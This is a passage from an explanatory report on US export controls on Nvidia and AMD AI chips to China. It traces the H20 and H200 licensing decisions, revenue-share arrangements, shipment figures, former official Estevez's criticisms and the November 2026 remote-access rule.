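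Moolenaar therefore proposed that Commerce let American companies sell chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones and raise the limit as Chinese chips improved. Nvidia could then sell better chips each time Huawei caught up. Estevez had ruled out a similar rising limit when he said he meant to stand on his floor. The proposal would also make an American company's product plans depend on Huawei's progress, which outsiders find hard to measure.

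Nvidia mainly argued that further controls would erode American competitiveness, as NBC Miami reported, and Huang has long maintained that they encourage Chinese alternatives. This is in tension with the claim that the H20 was a weak chip, because it has to be weak enough to be harmless and good enough that Chinese companies will choose it over Huawei's. A chip could be both if cheap inference helped Chinese businesses without doing much for the country's frontier models. That was a respectable position before reasoning models, and it may have been Raimondo's, but it was much harder to defend by July 2025.

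The Institute for Progress also objected that factories could not make enough AI chips to meet demand, so every H20 made for China took up capacity that could have produced a stronger chip for an American buyer. This objection applies well to future orders but not to the H20s that Nvidia had already built for Chinese customers.

### Fifteen per cent, and few sales

In August 2025 the administration approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on condition that the government receive 15% of the revenue. The Congressional Research Service said this might conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with the statute behind the export controls, which bars BIS from charging licence fees. According to Fortune, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 27 August that the government had not yet published a regulation to implement the arrangement. A few Chinese customers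 had received licences by then, but Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) records that the company had shipped nothing under them.

At the end of July, soon after Washington had allowed sales of the H20, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip, and Chinese officials urged companies to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that China might be using those concerns to press for better chips. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports by December, apparently to promote domestic chips.

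Nvidia recovered little of its H20 trade with China. In April it had warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it could no longer sell and parts it had agreed to buy, and the actual charge was $4.5 billion. NVIDIA (2025) reported that in the following quarter it sold no H20s to customers in China, but sold about $650 million worth to a buyer elsewhere. By November, licensed sales of the H20 had brought in about $50 million, according to a summary of the company's quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). At $12,000 a chip, that is around 4,000 H20s, compared with the 1.3 million that Chinese companies had ordered in the spring.

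## The H200: a chip above the line is sold to China

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia did not design it for China or alter it to fit under an export limit. The two chips have the same computing power, so the H200's TPP is also 15,832. That is 3.3 times the top line of 4,800 that BIS drew in October 2023. Under that rule, a company applying to send an H200 to China could expect a refusal.

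On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 anyway, with 25% going to the US government, according to the law-firm digest JD Supra. He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," he said, and controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

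### A ceiling drawn above the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule did not change the 2023 line, so the H200 still needs a licence. But BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

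| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Top line, October 2023 | 4,800 | No limit |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The MI325X, AMD's rival to the H200, falls less than 1% below the new TPP ceiling. The government seems to have set the ceiling to fit this chip, which AMD was already selling, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the government's earlier limit.

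To qualify for the easier review, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. The total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau is also capped at half of what American customers have received of the same product since its launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

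An independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications before it leaves, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The testing must take place in the United States, and the law firm Covington (2026) noted that BIS still presumes it will deny shipments to China from other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America first. The government then collects its 25% as an import tariff, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This detour probably has a legal purpose, because a tariff on imports avoids the constitutional objection to the 15% share of H20 revenue.

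The buyer must screen its customers and describe its physical security, and the exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Military users may not have access. Unless BIS agrees, a cloud company may not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name.

These checks are strict as written, but they depend on knowing what happens inside Chinese companies. Estevez had preferred a technical line because that is hard to know. BIS has two enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong, according to The Wire China's interviewer. Estevez called that "certainly not enough", though he thought officers had to stop illegal shipments before they reached China.

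### Many approvals, few deliveries

By 11 May 2026, BIS had cleared 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Defense Department has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military, but that does not by itself make them military users under the rule.

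Deliveries took much longer. On 14 July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that he also called the quantity "trivial". In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers, case by case. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

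Sales then picked up. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Its licensed H20 sales had been tiny by comparison. But on 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast.

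Beijing was certainly part of the problem. In the article that The Express Tribune carried, Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If all those chips had sold for a total of $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, a third of the lowest reported price for the much weaker H20. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold, or the number may be too high.

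### What Estevez would have done

Estevez told The Wire China in June 2026 that he would not have let Nvidia sell the H200. "An H200 is multiples better than the line that we had drawn," he said, and the TPP figures support this. He pointed out that on the day Trump announced the policy, the government was indicting people for smuggling the same type of chip.

The decision did not surprise Estevez. After leaving office, he and his colleagues met at Stanford to review their work on AI, and they thought one of the greatest risks was that Trump would relax the controls. Estevez called Trump "a transactional guy". He did not think trading away a control was always wrong, since countries do the same in arms control when they want a larger agreement. Neither the January rule nor the press release about it mentions anything China gave in return for the H200.

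He also conceded that export controls lose their force over time. He said they slow a rival down, but help only if American companies keep advancing. He thought they should end once they no longer served a purpose: "The controls are good until the Chinese can produce something as good". This significantly qualified his 2022 floor and brought him closer to Moolenaar's rising limit.

It is unclear how to apply this test. Huawei's best chip of 2025 had a TPP about twice the 2023 line, so China could already build a chip as good as the weakest ones the line covers. But Estevez compared China's chips with the best American ones and said China had "not reached parity". He also said China lacked the capacity to make comparable chips, partly because the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies have to connect weaker chips in more complicated ways, with worse software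 and higher power bills. On this view, a control stops being useful only when China can make an equal chip in quantity.

### Does lost revenue weaken American research?

Chip companies argue that their Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Estevez replied by quoting Raimondo at the Reagan forum: "Democracy is good for business." That slogan doesn't really address the companies' argument, but he accepted part of it elsewhere in the interview. He had decided against automatically blacklisting every subsidiary of a blacklisted company because some of the subsidiaries' purchases were harmless, and depriving American firms of that revenue could itself hurt national security.

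A better reply is that factory capacity is short, so a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to someone else, and Nvidia loses little. The January rule appears to reflect this, since exporters must show that Chinese sales will not displace American ones. But that condition also limits the extra revenue Nvidia can gain, because the revenue must come from chips it could not have sold elsewhere, and there are few of those if demand is strong. The revenue argument would be much stronger in a slump.

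### Can the United States keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler's phrase about the "American technology ecosystem" suggests similar reasoning. If Chinese developers write their software for American chips, they have a reason to keep buying them, and Huawei has a harder time winning customers.

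Estevez called this argument "specious". He said China had repeatedly learned a technology, undercut the market and then owned it, and he cited Made in China 2025, its 2015 industrial plan, as an example. He argued that access to American chips would keep China as a customer only "until they do it on their own". He also doubted that the chips were the part that mattered, saying that once a Chinese model runs on American hardware, "it's a Chinese stack at that point".

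He may have dismissed the argument too quickly. Software habits are hard to change, and a few more years of dependence could have some value even if China meant to end it eventually. But the policy also requires China to want the chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said in January that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline cited by Roy (2026) in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. The chips held up in Hong Kong suggest that he was largely right. Chinese companies wanted them, but their government was prepared to make them wait so that they would rely less on American technology.

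### Did the controls spur Chinese chipmaking?

Critics also say the controls pushed China into building its own chips. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited experts who thought American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Estevez replied that China would have put "a blinding effort" into self-sufficiency whatever the United States did.

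The 2015 plan supports his view of China's aims, but it is little evidence of how fast China would pursue them. Before 2022 a company such as Alibaba could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to help Huawei improve an inferior one. The controls gave such companies a reason to help. Estevez said that Beijing had "learned the playbook of chokepoints" by watching Washington, though he was referring to China's restrictions on rare earths. It seems likely that the controls increased Chinese demand for domestic chips while the restrictions on equipment made those chips harder to produce. The net effect depends on how many chips China can make.

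In the first months of 2026 BIS approved more than four times as many American chips for Chinese buyers as Kessler had thought Huawei could make in all of 2025. If Chinese output was still close to Kessler's figure, the approved sales would have greatly increased China's supply, and Estevez was right to think the controls were still working. If output has since grown several times, the H200 matters less to China and there is less reason to withhold it. James reported in August that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market, but that doesn't prove output had grown that much. Huawei's share would rise even with flat production if Beijing kept Nvidia out, and Chinese companies were still short of computing power in November.

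### Remote access

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one over the internet, for example in a data centre in Malaysia. Estevez considered this "a riskier issue" than smuggling. Smugglers bring in "a little drip here, a little drip there", he told The Wire China, which is probably not enough for large AI projects. A data centre abroad can offer thousands of chips at once, and the practice was legal. BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

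Five months after the interview, the government moved to close this gap. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 758 H200s, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion to China.

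Companies can design around the new threshold too. BIS adds up the computing of data centres that work together as a single system, but two that operate separately could each provide 750 H200s' worth. Morrison Foerster has already advised companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Estevez disliked parts of the AI Diffusion Rule but thought its requirements for security and remote access were good policy. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule, so Estevez's old bureau had not led the work.

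Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC, "and the remote access has been curtailed." The January policy therefore still stands, and BIS can keep approving H200 sales even though Nvidia has stopped making the chip. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Senate proposals to tighten control, which would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips and have Commerce track where the chips go. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to a Senate committee on 17 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026).
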